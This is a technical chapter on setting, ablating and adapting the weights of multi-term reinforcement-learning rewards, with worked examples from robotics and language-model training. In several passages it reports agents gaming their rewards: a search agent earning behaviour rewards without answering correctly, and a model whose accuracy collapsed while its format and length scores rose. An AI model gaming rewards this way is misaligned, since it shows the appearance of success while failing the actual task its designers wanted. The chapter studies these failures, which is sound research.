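Designers can also get feedback on weights without training an agent each time. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of the moon-landing reward. An expert had watched pairs of landings and marked the better one in each. After every change of weights, the participants saw the return of both landings in each pair. Six of them also saw an alignment score, which without ties is

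$$\frac{\text{pairs ranked as the expert did} - \text{pairs ranked the other way}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A reward that agrees with the expert on 12 of 15 pairs scores 0.6. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the score and 20% if not. The group without the score had only five people, and its standard error was also 20 points, as it would be if one person's reward always worked and the other four never did. Even with the score, participants changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it.

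Tuning the weights can't always fix a reward whose terms are wrong. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) adjusted the weights of many candidate rewards for a racing game so that each matched the best one as closely as possible. This improved some of them but was not always enough.

### What removing a term shows

An ablation tests whether a term is needed. The designer sets the term's weight to zero, retrains the agent with everything else unchanged, and compares the task scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes ablation from sensitivity analysis, which changes a weight without removing the term.

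The drop in score shows what a term contributes when all the other terms are present. It can be misleading if another term does the same job. Suppose a delivery robot earns one reward for progress along its route and another for passing checkpoints:

| Progress reward | Checkpoint reward | Successful deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 90% |
| Yes | No | 88% |
| No | Yes | 88% |
| No | No | 20% |

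Removing either reward costs 2 percentage points, so a designer who removed them one at a time might conclude that neither matters and delete both. Success would then drop by 70 points. A fourth run, with both terms removed, reveals the overlap:

$$\text{overlap} = \text{loss}_{AB} - \text{loss}_A - \text{loss}_B = 70 - 2 - 2 = 66$$

A negative result means that the terms depend on each other. Selder and colleagues found an example in a task where a simulated arm used a joystick to park a toy car. Success was 100% with the distance and bonus terms together, 40% with distance alone and 0% with the bonus alone. Removing the bonus therefore lowered success by 60 points, and removing the distance term lowered it by 100. These losses add up to 160 points, but removing both terms could lower success by at most 100, so the overlap is −60 or lower.

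These numbers are easy to misread, as *MedCalc-R1* (2026) shows. The paper trained a language model on medical calculations. Removing a reward for medical knowledge lowered performance by 4.49%, removing a second reward lowered it by 5.06%, and removing both lowered it by 11.74%. The paper concludes that the two rewards are complementary. But the drop from removing both is 2.19 points larger than the two separate drops combined, which suggests that each reward partly makes up for the other when it is missing.

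An ablation can also mislead because the designer tuned the other weights with the removed term present. Suppose that each second of walking gives a robot 1.0 for speed, 0.4 for progress and −0.8 for energy use, a total of 0.6, while standing still gives 0. Without the speed term, walking totals −0.4, so the robot stands still and the speed term looks essential. But if the designer also halved the energy weight, walking would total 0, and reducing the weight further would make walking score higher than standing still again.

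A fair comparison therefore requires retuning the remaining weights after each removal, with as much effort as went into tuning the full reward. Few ablations do this. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026), for example, removed one term at a time and kept the other weights fixed. Removing its reward for search quality lowered the average score from 51.7 to 49.1, but retuning the other weights might have recovered some of that loss.

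Booth and colleagues similarly warn about testing parts of a learning algorithm by removing them. If the designer fitted the reward to the complete algorithm, removing almost any part may hurt performance, even a part that would not help with another reward.

### Two robot arms and a pair of earphones

In *FlowDPG*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026) removed two reward terms, separately and together. They trained a pair of robot arms to assemble AirPods in eight stages, from picking up the case to putting it down with both earphones inside. The reward had a term for progress within the task, a bonus for each new stage and a final reward for success. A separate model estimated the progress and current stage from camera images.

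| Reward | Episodes that completed all eight stages |
|---|---|
| Full reward | 92% |
| Without progress | 80% |
| Without stage bonus | 76% |
| Final reward only | 60% |

Removing the progress term lowered performance by 12 points, removing the stage bonus lowered it by 16, and removing both lowered it by 32. The combined drop is only 4 points more than the sum of the separate drops, so the two terms overlap little and each seems to contribute something of its own. With the final reward alone, the robot did slightly worse than the imitation-trained baseline policy, which succeeded 64% of the time. The robot often skipped the earphones and put the case straight down, because holding a closed case looks much the same before and after the assembly.

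The percentages are consistent with 25 test episodes per version, the number used in the main comparison, so each episode accounts for 4 percentage points. The full reward beat the two partial versions by only three and four episodes, which could easily be chance. Its eight-episode lead over the final reward alone is harder to attribute to chance. Reliably detecting a true difference between 92% and 80% would take about 130 episodes per version, even ignoring variation between training runs.

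Shi and colleagues also describe a different pattern of failure for each version. They report that coverage eroded gradually without the progress term, and that without the stage bonus the robot had little reason to finish a stage instead of hovering near its end. The stage results don't distinguish between these two explanations, because the two versions completed exactly the same share of episodes through each of the first five stages and differed by a single episode from then on.

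### Robots that map a room

*COLMAR* (Pham, Conover and Bera, 2026) trained up to four simulated robots to scan a room together. Each robot earned a reward for covering surfaces that the others weren't looking at, plus a share of a team bonus for newly discovered areas. Three penalties discouraged wasted movement, collisions and crowding.

| Reward | Accuracy | Coverage | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
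| Full reward | 88.2% | 80.9% | 0.07 |
| Without unique coverage | 86.8% | 79.0% | 0.08 |
| Without team bonus | 87.4% | 79.6% | 0.08 |
| Without any penalties | 82.1% | 74.9% | 0.14 |

The penalties look by far the most important, but the comparison is uneven. Pham and colleagues removed all three penalties at once, so the table can't show which of them mattered. They removed the two exploration rewards only one at a time, and these clearly overlap, since both are given for discovering new areas. Removing both would leave the robots with no positive reward for exploring, and the loss would probably be much larger than in either row.

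The penalties prevented collisions, and the robots covered less of the room without them. At these weights, the penalties therefore did not conflict with the main goal.

### An unfinished set of ablations

Verma's search agent answers questions by looking up documents. Its reward had one term for correctness, based on how many words the answer shared with the reference answer, and another for drawing on the retrieved text. Three penalties discouraged excessive searches, repeated queries and malformed commands.

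With a plain weighted sum of these terms, the agent's accuracy on separate test questions was about 26.8% after 500 training steps. By step 1,000 it had dropped to 19.9%, although the training reward had risen to about 0.50. The agent had learned to earn the behaviour rewards without answering correctly. Verma then multiplied those terms by a gate that is zero for a completely wrong answer and rises gradually as the answer improves. A version without the gate kept training but did worse.

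In another ablation, Verma kept only the correctness reward. The agent made more and more pointless searches, learning collapsed, and Verma stopped the run after about 600 steps. Verma explains that a single term can stop giving a useful signal, but several different terms rarely do so at once. This is plausible, but because the ablation removed all four other terms together, it can't show which of them had prevented the collapse.

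Removing the terms one at a time would help to answer that, but none of those runs finished:

| Term removed | Status |
|---|---|
| Use of retrieved text | Ran out of memory near step 618 |
| Penalty for excessive searches | Paused near step 250 |
| Penalty for repeated queries | Not started |

The pointless searching suggests that the search penalty was important, but Verma paused the run that could confirm this. Verma labels the evidence for each claim as strong, moderate or pending, which most ablation tables don't do.

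The book also shows how unreliable the scores can be. The same agent had an overall accuracy of 30.8% in one evaluation and 23.1% in another, each with 500 questions per dataset, and Verma hasn't found out why. That gap is larger than most of the ablation effects above. On one dataset, the agent scored 66.7% with about 36 questions and 55.6% with 500. With 36 questions, the margin of error is about 15 points either way.

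### Results that depend on the test

Removing a term can improve one measure and worsen another. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) trained a language model to use software tools and removed each of the five reward terms in turn. Without the term that scored the quality of a command's arguments, the model lost 4.2 points on one benchmark but improved on another, apparently because it issued commands more aggressively.

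*Effects of Structural Reward Shaping on Biophysical Properties in RL-Trained Plasmid Generators* (2026) trained a model to write DNA sequences for plasmids, small rings of DNA, and found that the effect of removing a penalty for repeated sequences depended on how random the output was. It checked 4,000 sequences from each version of the model. At one randomness setting, removing the penalty raised the pass rate from 66.9% to 72.2%, but a measure of diversity fell from 0.578 to 0.394. At a higher setting, the full reward had the highest pass rate of all the versions. Someone who tested only the pass rate at the first setting would have dropped the penalty.

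### What a tuning report needs

Researchers should judge every version of the reward by a task measure that stays the same when the weights change. Booth and colleagues suggest defining the reward twice, once to state the real problem and once as a setting that helps the algorithm learn. Researchers should also report the score on each term separately, since in Verma's work the total reward kept rising while the accuracy of the answers fell.

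Weight tuning should use several training runs with different random seeds, and the final comparison should use new seeds. Booth and colleagues chose a reward for which two algorithms differed by about 232,000 fed steps over ten runs. In 30 further runs, the gap was roughly 124,000. The first figure was probably inflated because they had chosen the most extreme case. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* guards against this by repeating the whole search with five seeds, then training each winning configuration with ten new seeds.

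For each important term, the report should include results at several weights as well as zero, and results with terms removed together if they might overlap. With five terms, the full reward, every single removal and every pair make 16 versions, or 80 training runs at five seeds each. Selder and colleagues needed 12 to 72 hours for a run, so all 80 would take 40 to 240 days on one machine, which helps explain why such complete tests are rare. Removing pairs only where two terms reward similar behaviour would require fewer runs.

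The last test should use conditions that were not used in tuning, such as a harder layout, another learning algorithm or a new set of rooms. Pham and colleagues tried their full reward on a second collection of rooms, where it worked slightly better, but they ran the ablation only on the first.

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, calls for researchers to report explicitly how they designed their rewards. Selder and colleagues note that failed rewards rarely appear in publications, so other designers repeat the same trials. Listing the weights that failed and the behaviour each one produced would take almost no extra work, because the designer has already done those runs.

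## Weights that change during training

The best weights for the start of training may be wrong later. A progress bonus can guide a robot that has never finished its task but distract one that usually finishes it. A designer can therefore let the weights change with the training step t:

$$R^{(t)} = w_1^{(t)} r_1 + \dots + w_K^{(t)} r_K$$

The weights can follow a fixed schedule, or a rule can adjust them using a target score, the task reward, the gradients, or statistics of the rewards.

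A temporary change in the weights can get an agent past a local optimum before they reach the values the designer wants. A lasting change alters the trade-off between goals, because an agent that keeps training adapts to the final weights. In that case, fixed weights might have produced the same agent, so a fair test compares changing weights with well-tuned fixed ones.

### Fading out a dense reward

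In *AtomicRL*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained robot arms on tasks with several subtasks, such as moving every piece of bread on a table to a plate. Their reward adds a progress term to the reward for finishing the whole task. At policy update n, the progress term has the weight

$$\alpha_n = \alpha_0\left[1-(1-\rho)\,\text{clip}\left(\frac{n-n_s}{n_e-n_s},\,0,\,1\right)\right]$$

The clip function keeps the fraction between 0 and 1, so the weight stays at α₀ until update n_s, falls linearly to ρα₀ at update n_e, and then stays there. For example, if α₀ is 1, ρ is 0 and the fade runs from update 50 to update 150, the weight is 0.5 at update 100 and 0 from update 150 onward.

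The progress term is potential-based except on the last step of an episode, when the robot gets no shaping reward. The robot therefore keeps the potential it has built up, which is the flaw Grześ found in his own earlier proposal. Without discounting, a robot that completes four of five subtasks and then fails keeps about 0.8α in shaping reward. Fading the weight to zero removes this leftover reward by the end of training.

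Zhang and colleagues compared several rewards on ten simulated tasks, with 50 attempts at each. They used both standard PPO and a version that reduces how much a failed subtask counts against the completed subtasks before it:

| Reward | Success with PPO | Success with modified PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing only | 78.2% | 87.8% |
| Bonus for each subtask | 80.2% | 89.4% |
| Constant progress term | 81.8% | 89.0% |
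| Fading progress term | not tested | 89.6% |

Fading the dense term gained 0.6 percentage points over keeping it constant, or three attempts out of 500. Changing credit assignment made a much larger difference. Testing fading with standard PPO, where the dense term helped most, would have been more informative.

A schedule also doesn't depend on how well the agent is doing. If a robot hasn't learned to finish the task by update n_e, it faces the sparse reward problem again. Raising a car's collision penalty over time, as Knox and colleagues suggest, has a similar risk, because the penalty may grow before the car has learned to avoid collisions.

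### Raising a weight until the agent meets a target

A designer who can state a minimum score for a goal can let its weight rise until the agent reaches that score. Suppose a delivery robot should be as fast as possible while scoring at least d for care. The standard method trains it on speed plus λ times care, and updates the multiplier λ as it goes:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\,[\,0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(d - J_{\text{care}})\,]$$

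J_care is the robot's current average score for care, and η sets the step size. If the target is 4, the robot scores 1, and η is 0.1, the multiplier rises by 0.3. Once the robot scores above 4, the multiplier falls. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Moskovitz and colleagues used constrained optimisation to stop language models from over-optimising learned reward models.

The multiplier spares the designer from choosing a weight between the goals, but like fixed weights, it can miss a balanced policy. For the delivery policies that score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), the weighted sums are 10 for the fast policy, 4 + 4λ for the balanced one and 10λ for the careful one. The fast policy is best when λ is below 1, and the careful one is best when λ is above 1. If the robot always follows the best policy for the current multiplier, it will alternate between these two and be careful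 about 40% of the time. Its average score for care is then 4, as required, but the final policy depends on when training stops.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, used a related rule with limits on each weight. They trained a 14-billion-parameter language model to judge which of two answers is better. The model writes a discussion between several speakers before giving a verdict, and four reward terms score the verdict, the quality of the discussion, whether having a discussion helped, and the format. Every five training steps, the rule compares each term's average with a target and computes

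$$\tilde w_k = w_k\,(1 + a\,\delta_k) \qquad\qquad w_k \leftarrow 0.3\,w_k + 0.7\,\tilde w_k$$

Here δ_k is the target minus the average. The factor a is 0.5 when the model is below the target and 0.1 when it is above. Between the two calculations, the rule limits w̃_k to a range the designer has set.

The verdict term starts with a weight of 5 and has a target of 0.95. If the model averages 0.75, then w̃ is 5.5 and the new weight is 5.35. If the gap stayed the same, the weight would almost reach its ceiling of 10 after 11 updates. Weights fall much more slowly. The format target is 0.99, so even a perfect format score lowers that weight by only 0.07% per update.

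The ceilings can also cancel the adjustment. The verdict and discussion weights start at 5 and 2, and their ceilings are 10 and 4. If the model stays well below both targets, both weights reach their ceilings and return to their starting ratio of 5:2.

With GDPO, the changing weights raised the judge's accuracy from 89.7% to 91.3% on one benchmark and from 85.0% to 87.5% on another. With GRPO, they raised it from 87.5% to 90.0% and from 84.0% to 85.6%. Qian and colleagues report only one fixed-weight version for each algorithm, so a different fixed set of weights might have matched these gains.

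### Learning the weights from the task reward

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, trained the weights to improve the task reward directly. The weight can be different for every state and action:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + z(s,a)\,f(s,a)$$

The task reward is r, the shaping reward is f, and the learned weight is z. The method alternates between improving the policy on the combined reward r̃ and adjusting z to raise the return from r alone.

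The second step requires an estimate of how a change in the weight would have changed the policy. For a policy with one parameter θ and a single weight z, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = \frac{dJ}{d\theta}\cdot\frac{d\theta}{dz}$$

where J is the expected task return. Suppose an agent chooses between actions A and B with equal probability, and θ is the log-odds of A. Action A earns 0.1 more shaping reward, but its task return is 2 points lower. Raising z by 1 would increase the next change in θ by 0.025 times the learning rate. Raising θ by a small amount lowers the task return by half that amount. The product is negative, so the rule lowers z. If z falls below zero, the bonus for A becomes a penalty.

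Hu and colleagues tested three ways of estimating this effect. In their task, an agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps. The task reward was −1 if the pole fell, and the shaping reward was 0.1 for pushing in the helpful direction. In the version with discrete actions, PPO alone balanced the pole for about 170 steps, and every method that used the shaping reward got close to 200.

The researchers then reversed the shaping reward, so that the agent lost 0.1 whenever it reduced the tilt. The agent performed poorly throughout training when this reward was added directly, and also when it was converted into a potential-based form, even though that form leaves the optimal policies unchanged. With continuous actions, the agent reached about 180 steps using two versions of the learned weights and about 130 using the third. The weights became negative, which turned the penalties for reducing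 the tilt into bonuses.

A single learned weight worked better than state-dependent weights when the shaping reward was entirely helpful or entirely harmful. The state-dependent weights worked better when the reward was helpful for a pole leaning right and harmful for one leaning left.

Another test gave five simulated robots a shaping reward for using little torque, which conflicted with moving well. In the hopping task, two versions of the method far outperformed the other approaches. The robots trained with these versions first reduced their torque and then increased it again. This is the right result if the torque reward was only meant to help the robots learn the task. If the designer also wanted to save energy, the method would have discarded that goal, because the upper level of the optimisation counts only the task reward.

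The method also needs some task reward to learn from. If a robot has never reached its marker, its task return has been the same in every episode, so the method estimates that every weight has zero effect.

### Using gradients to set the weights

A different approach compares the policy changes that each reward term would produce on its own. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, calculate each term's gradient ∇J_i, the direction that would improve that term fastest. They then update the weights with

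$$I_i = \nabla J_i \cdot \sum_k \nabla J_k \qquad\qquad w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\,e^{\eta I_i/\mu}}{\sum_k w_k\,e^{\eta I_k/\mu}}$$

where η and μ control the speed. A term gains weight if its gradient is large or points in the same direction as the others.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients are (2, 0) for accuracy, (1, 1) for clarity and (−1, 1) for conciseness. They add up to (2, 2), so I is 4 for accuracy, 4 for clarity and 0 for conciseness. If the weights start equal and η/μ is 0.1, they become 0.37, 0.37 and 0.25. Conciseness loses weight because it conflicts with accuracy, even though the designer may care about it just as much. The rule also depends on the rewards' units, since multiplying a reward by 10 multiplies its gradient by 10.

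Lu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with rewards for these three goals. The figures below are averages over the best trade-offs that each GRPO run found:

| Weights | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, favouring accuracy | 83.6% | 831 | 0.948 |
| Fixed, equal | 83.0% | 861 | 0.960 |
| Fixed, favouring short, clear answers | 83.5% | 842 | 0.950 |
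| Gradient-based | 83.6% | 650 | 0.980 |

The gradient-based weights shortened the answers by more than a fifth without reducing accuracy. But in another experiment in the same paper, with different training settings, fixed weights favouring short, clear answers gave almost the same result: 83.7% accuracy, 650 tokens and a clarity score of 0.970. Better training settings may therefore have closed the gap without changing the weights. With two other models of about the same size, shorter answers reduced accuracy, and the method produced only limited gains.

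That other experiment also gives a rough idea of how much results vary between runs. It multiplied the whole reward by a number between 0.5 and 2, depending on how much the latest policy extended the set of best trade-offs. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any such multiplier, so the method should have had little effect. Yet accuracy changed by −0.7 to +1.8 percentage points, and answer length by up to about 80 tokens in either direction.

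Calculating a separate gradient for each term slows training considerably. In a test with two terms, He and colleagues found that it increased the time per training step by 159% to 189%. For a 3-billion-parameter model, a GRPO step took 344 seconds instead of 119. Lu and colleagues reduced the computation by using only the middle layers of the network. Their method reached its best trade-offs in 63 steps on average instead of 72, but that saving is small compared with the added time per step.

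Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective*, change the combined gradient instead of the weights. Their method ranks the goals by priority and builds perpendicular directions from their gradients. Rewriting the summed gradient in those directions leaves it unchanged, although the paper says this step removes conflicts with higher-priority goals. Only the next step changes the update, by limiting how far it can go in each direction. The method beat GRPO and GDPO at extracting terms from product pages, but it also smoothed the rewards and corrected biased user feedback, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the limits.

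### Using the spread of the rewards

The average and spread of each reward are much cheaper to calculate than its gradient. He and colleagues' method, SAW, divides a term's standard deviation by its mean and sets the weights in proportion to the result:

$$CV_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k} \qquad\qquad w_k = \frac{CV_k}{\sum_l CV_l}$$

For a pass-or-fail term with pass rate p, this ratio is √((1 − p)/p). It is 3 at a pass rate of 10%, 1 at 50% and 0.23 at 95%. A term that the model has nearly mastered therefore loses most of its weight.

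Adding a constant to every score changes the ratio, even though it makes no difference to GRPO. For a term with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, adding 10 points would reduce the ratio from 0.5 to 0.08. He and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which also arises when they shift a reward to make negative scores positive.

In a tool-calling test, the correctness reward levelled off after about 25 to 30 steps, so SAW moved weight to the format reward. The models learned the format sooner, and their benchmark accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points across two model sizes and two algorithms. The correctness reward stopped improving long before the models mastered the task, since even the best scored only 37% on the benchmark. SAW also improved the quality and conciseness of summaries, raising their combined score from 18.2 to 18.8 out of 20 with GRPO. It added less than 3% to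 the time per step.

### AMRP's three signals

Yuan and colleagues developed Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP) after the run in which a model's accuracy collapsed while its format and length scores rose. AMRP keeps a running average μ_i and standard deviation σ_i for each reward term. Both come from a moving average that gives 10% of the weight to the latest batch in the mathematics experiment. From these it calculates three signals:

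$$S_i = \text{softplus}\,[\,5(\bar\mu - \mu_i)\,] \qquad V_i = 1 + \frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i} \qquad P_i = \text{softplus}(-5\,\Delta_i)$$

The function softplus(x) is ln(1 + eˣ), which is always positive and rises with x. The shortfall signal S is large when a term's average is below the mean of all the terms, μ̄. The volatility signal V is large when the scores vary a lot relative to their average. The progress signal P depends on Δ, the latest change in the running average, and is larger when the term has stalled or got worse. (The formulas show the settings for mathematics and leave out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.)

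AMRP multiplies the signals and rescales the results so that the K weights average 1:

$$w_i = K\,\frac{S_i V_i P_i}{\sum_j S_j V_j P_j}$$

Suppose a model averages 0.10 on accuracy and 0.95 on both format and length, all scored as pass or fail. Its running average for accuracy has just fallen by 0.01, and the other two have each risen by 0.01.

| | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
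| Shortfall S | 2.89 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Volatility V | 4.00 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Progress P | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Product | 8.31 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Weight | 2.88 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

A correct answer that fails on format and length now earns 2.88, while a wrong answer that passes both earns 0.12. With equal weights, the wrong answer would earn more. If the averages later reached 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7 and stopped changing, the weights would move back to 1.32, 0.84 and 0.84.

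The shortfall and volatility signals almost entirely determine the weights here. The running average can change by at most 0.1 per step, and usually changes far less, so the progress signal stays close to 0.69. SAW's simpler ratio would give similar weights in this example, with 2.60 for accuracy and 0.20 for each of the others. Yuan and colleagues did not compare AMRP with SAW.

### Accuracy, format and length

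Yuan and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on 10,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three benchmarks. They also tested two rules from DRBO, a method published in 2025. One raises the weight of low-scoring terms and the other that of terms that have recently improved. All the trained models in this table used GRPO, and the scores are averages over the benchmarks:

| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
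|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed, equal | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Fixed, favouring accuracy | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 80.1 |
| DRBO, raising low scorers | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 79.2 |
| DRBO, raising recent improvers | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

AMRP produced the most accurate model, improving accuracy by 4.8 points over the untrained model. Training with equal weights lowered accuracy by 18.4 points, and avoiding that drop accounts for most of AMRP's 23.2-point lead over equal weights.

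AMRP's gain in accuracy came with lower scores for format and length, and its mean over the three criteria was lower than that of every other trained model in the table. Most of the loss was on the harder benchmarks, where long solutions ran out of space. A designer who mainly wants correct answers would still choose AMRP, but its gain in accuracy partly reflects a different trade-off between the goals. With another model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, accuracy rose from 15.9 with equal weights to 18.6 with AMRP, while format and length stayed near 97.

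The fixed weights favouring accuracy were 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each of the other terms. A correct answer that fails on both format and length earns 1.5, the same as a wrong answer that passes both. These weights remove the shortcut's advantage but don't give the correct answer one. Weights of 2.4, 0.3 and 0.3 would give the correct answer four times the reward of the wrong one, and an accuracy-only reward would remove the shortcut. Yuan and colleagues tested neither, so it is unclear whether AMRP's advantage comes from changing the weights during training or from putting much more weight on accuracy.

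The size of the gain is also uncertain because each result comes from one training run. The hardest benchmark has only 30 different problems, so solving one more raises the overall average by 1.1 points. Another run started AMRP with the 1.5 : 0.75 : 0.75 weights. In the mathematics experiment, AMRP replaces its weights after every step without using the old ones, so this run differed from the main one only in the weights for the first step. It still scored 57.4 on accuracy and 78.1 on format, compared with 60.7 and 70.2 in the main run.

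That difference of 3.3 points makes the ablations hard to interpret. Accuracy was 57.0 without the shortfall signal, 56.3 without volatility and 57.1 without progress. Yuan and colleagues also tested the full method with 11 variations on the default settings, and those variations averaged 57.4, close to the ablation scores. The default had the highest average, and two of the variations scored below the untrained model.

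AMRP's advantage over fixed weights was smaller with other algorithms. It raised accuracy from 52.5 to 57.2 with GDPO and from 54.3 to 57.8 with PPO. These gains are not much larger than the difference between the two nearly identical runs.

AMRP had a larger effect on a question-answering task with rewards for correct answers and for good citations. In one case, the model cited a document that contained the name the question asked for, but described a government department without giving the name. On 200 test questions that needed long explanations, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 21.7 for correctness and 38.9 for citations before training. Training with equal weights raised its citation score to 71.7 but lowered its correctness score to 14.8. With AMRP, it scored 65.3 for correctness and 77.0 for citations, so it improved on both goals compared with equal weights. Qwen3-4B's correctness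 score on the same questions rose much less, from 18.0 to 23.5.

### A moving target

Changing the weights changes the reward function the agent is trying to maximise. If an agent scores 0.9 on one term and 0.1 on another, its reward is 1.0 when both weights are 1. If the weights change to 0.5 and 1.5, its reward drops to 0.6 although its behaviour is the same. A critic trained on the old weights would still predict 1.0, so PPO would treat the agent's usual actions as worse than expected until the critic had adjusted to the new weights. GRPO avoids this because it has no critic and scores all responses in a group with the same weights. A separate critic for each term would also help, since the algorithm could apply the new weights to the critics' existing predictions.

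Lu and colleagues prove that the ratio between any two of their weights stays bounded if the step sizes shrink fast enough. The weights therefore can't fall to zero or grow without limit, but the bound can be very loose. With three terms, gradient norms of at most 1 and step sizes (η/μ) that sum to 2, it allows one weight to become about 163,000 (e¹²) times as large as another that started at the same value. The theorem also doesn't show that the weights settle at useful values.

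In experiments with AMRP, frequent weight changes did not make training worse. Updating the weights on every step gave an accuracy of 60.7, while updating them every two, four or eight steps gave 59.1, 58.3 and 58.7.

### More settings to tune

An adaptive rule replaces fixed weights with its own settings. Three reward terms have only two independent ratios between their weights, while AMRP has five main settings. Yuan and colleagues used different values of these settings for mathematics, each of the two question-answering datasets and open-ended conversation. JudgePanel's rule needs a starting weight, a target, a floor and a ceiling for each of its four terms, plus settings for update speed.

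These settings may still be easier to choose than good weights. Every version of AMRP that Yuan and colleagues tried with Qwen3-4B and GRPO scored at least 54.5 on accuracy, compared with 45.9 for the better set of fixed weights. SAW has almost nothing to tune, but its gains were smaller.

### When a low score is misleading

Raising the weight of a lagging term makes sense only if the agent can improve on it and the designer cares about it. With GDPO, the DRBO rule that favours low-scoring terms reached an accuracy of 43.0, compared with 52.5 for fixed weights, while its format and length scores were both 99.6. One likely reason is that the untrained model scored far lower on format than on accuracy, so the rule would first have raised the weight on format. With PPO, the same rule improved accuracy from 54.3 to 55.7, but the model used the required format only 2.4% of the time.

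Designers can limit this problem by stating their priorities. JudgePanel's rule sets a higher floor and ceiling for the verdict than for the other terms. SAW and AMRP both let the designer multiply the adaptive weights by fixed ones. When Yuan and colleagues used fixed weights of 1.5 : 0.75 : 0.75 with AMRP throughout training, accuracy was 60.2, about the same as without them. Priorities can therefore be combined with AMRP, but the test doesn't show whether they can protect an important goal from a less important one, because accuracy was already the term that lagged most.

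Reward statistics also can't show whether a term measures the right thing. In the worked example, AMRP gave a weight of 2.88 to a term with a 10% pass rate. It would give the same weight to a faulty checker that passed 10% of answers at random, and the model would learn almost nothing from the other two terms. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that AMRP does not validate the rewards. Their test on open-ended conversation could not have exposed such a fault, because the reward model used in training also scored the final answers.

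Hu and colleagues' method can correct some faulty terms, as it did when it gave negative weights to the reversed shaping reward. It can do this because it evaluates every weight by a separate task reward, so it would not correct a mistake in that reward.
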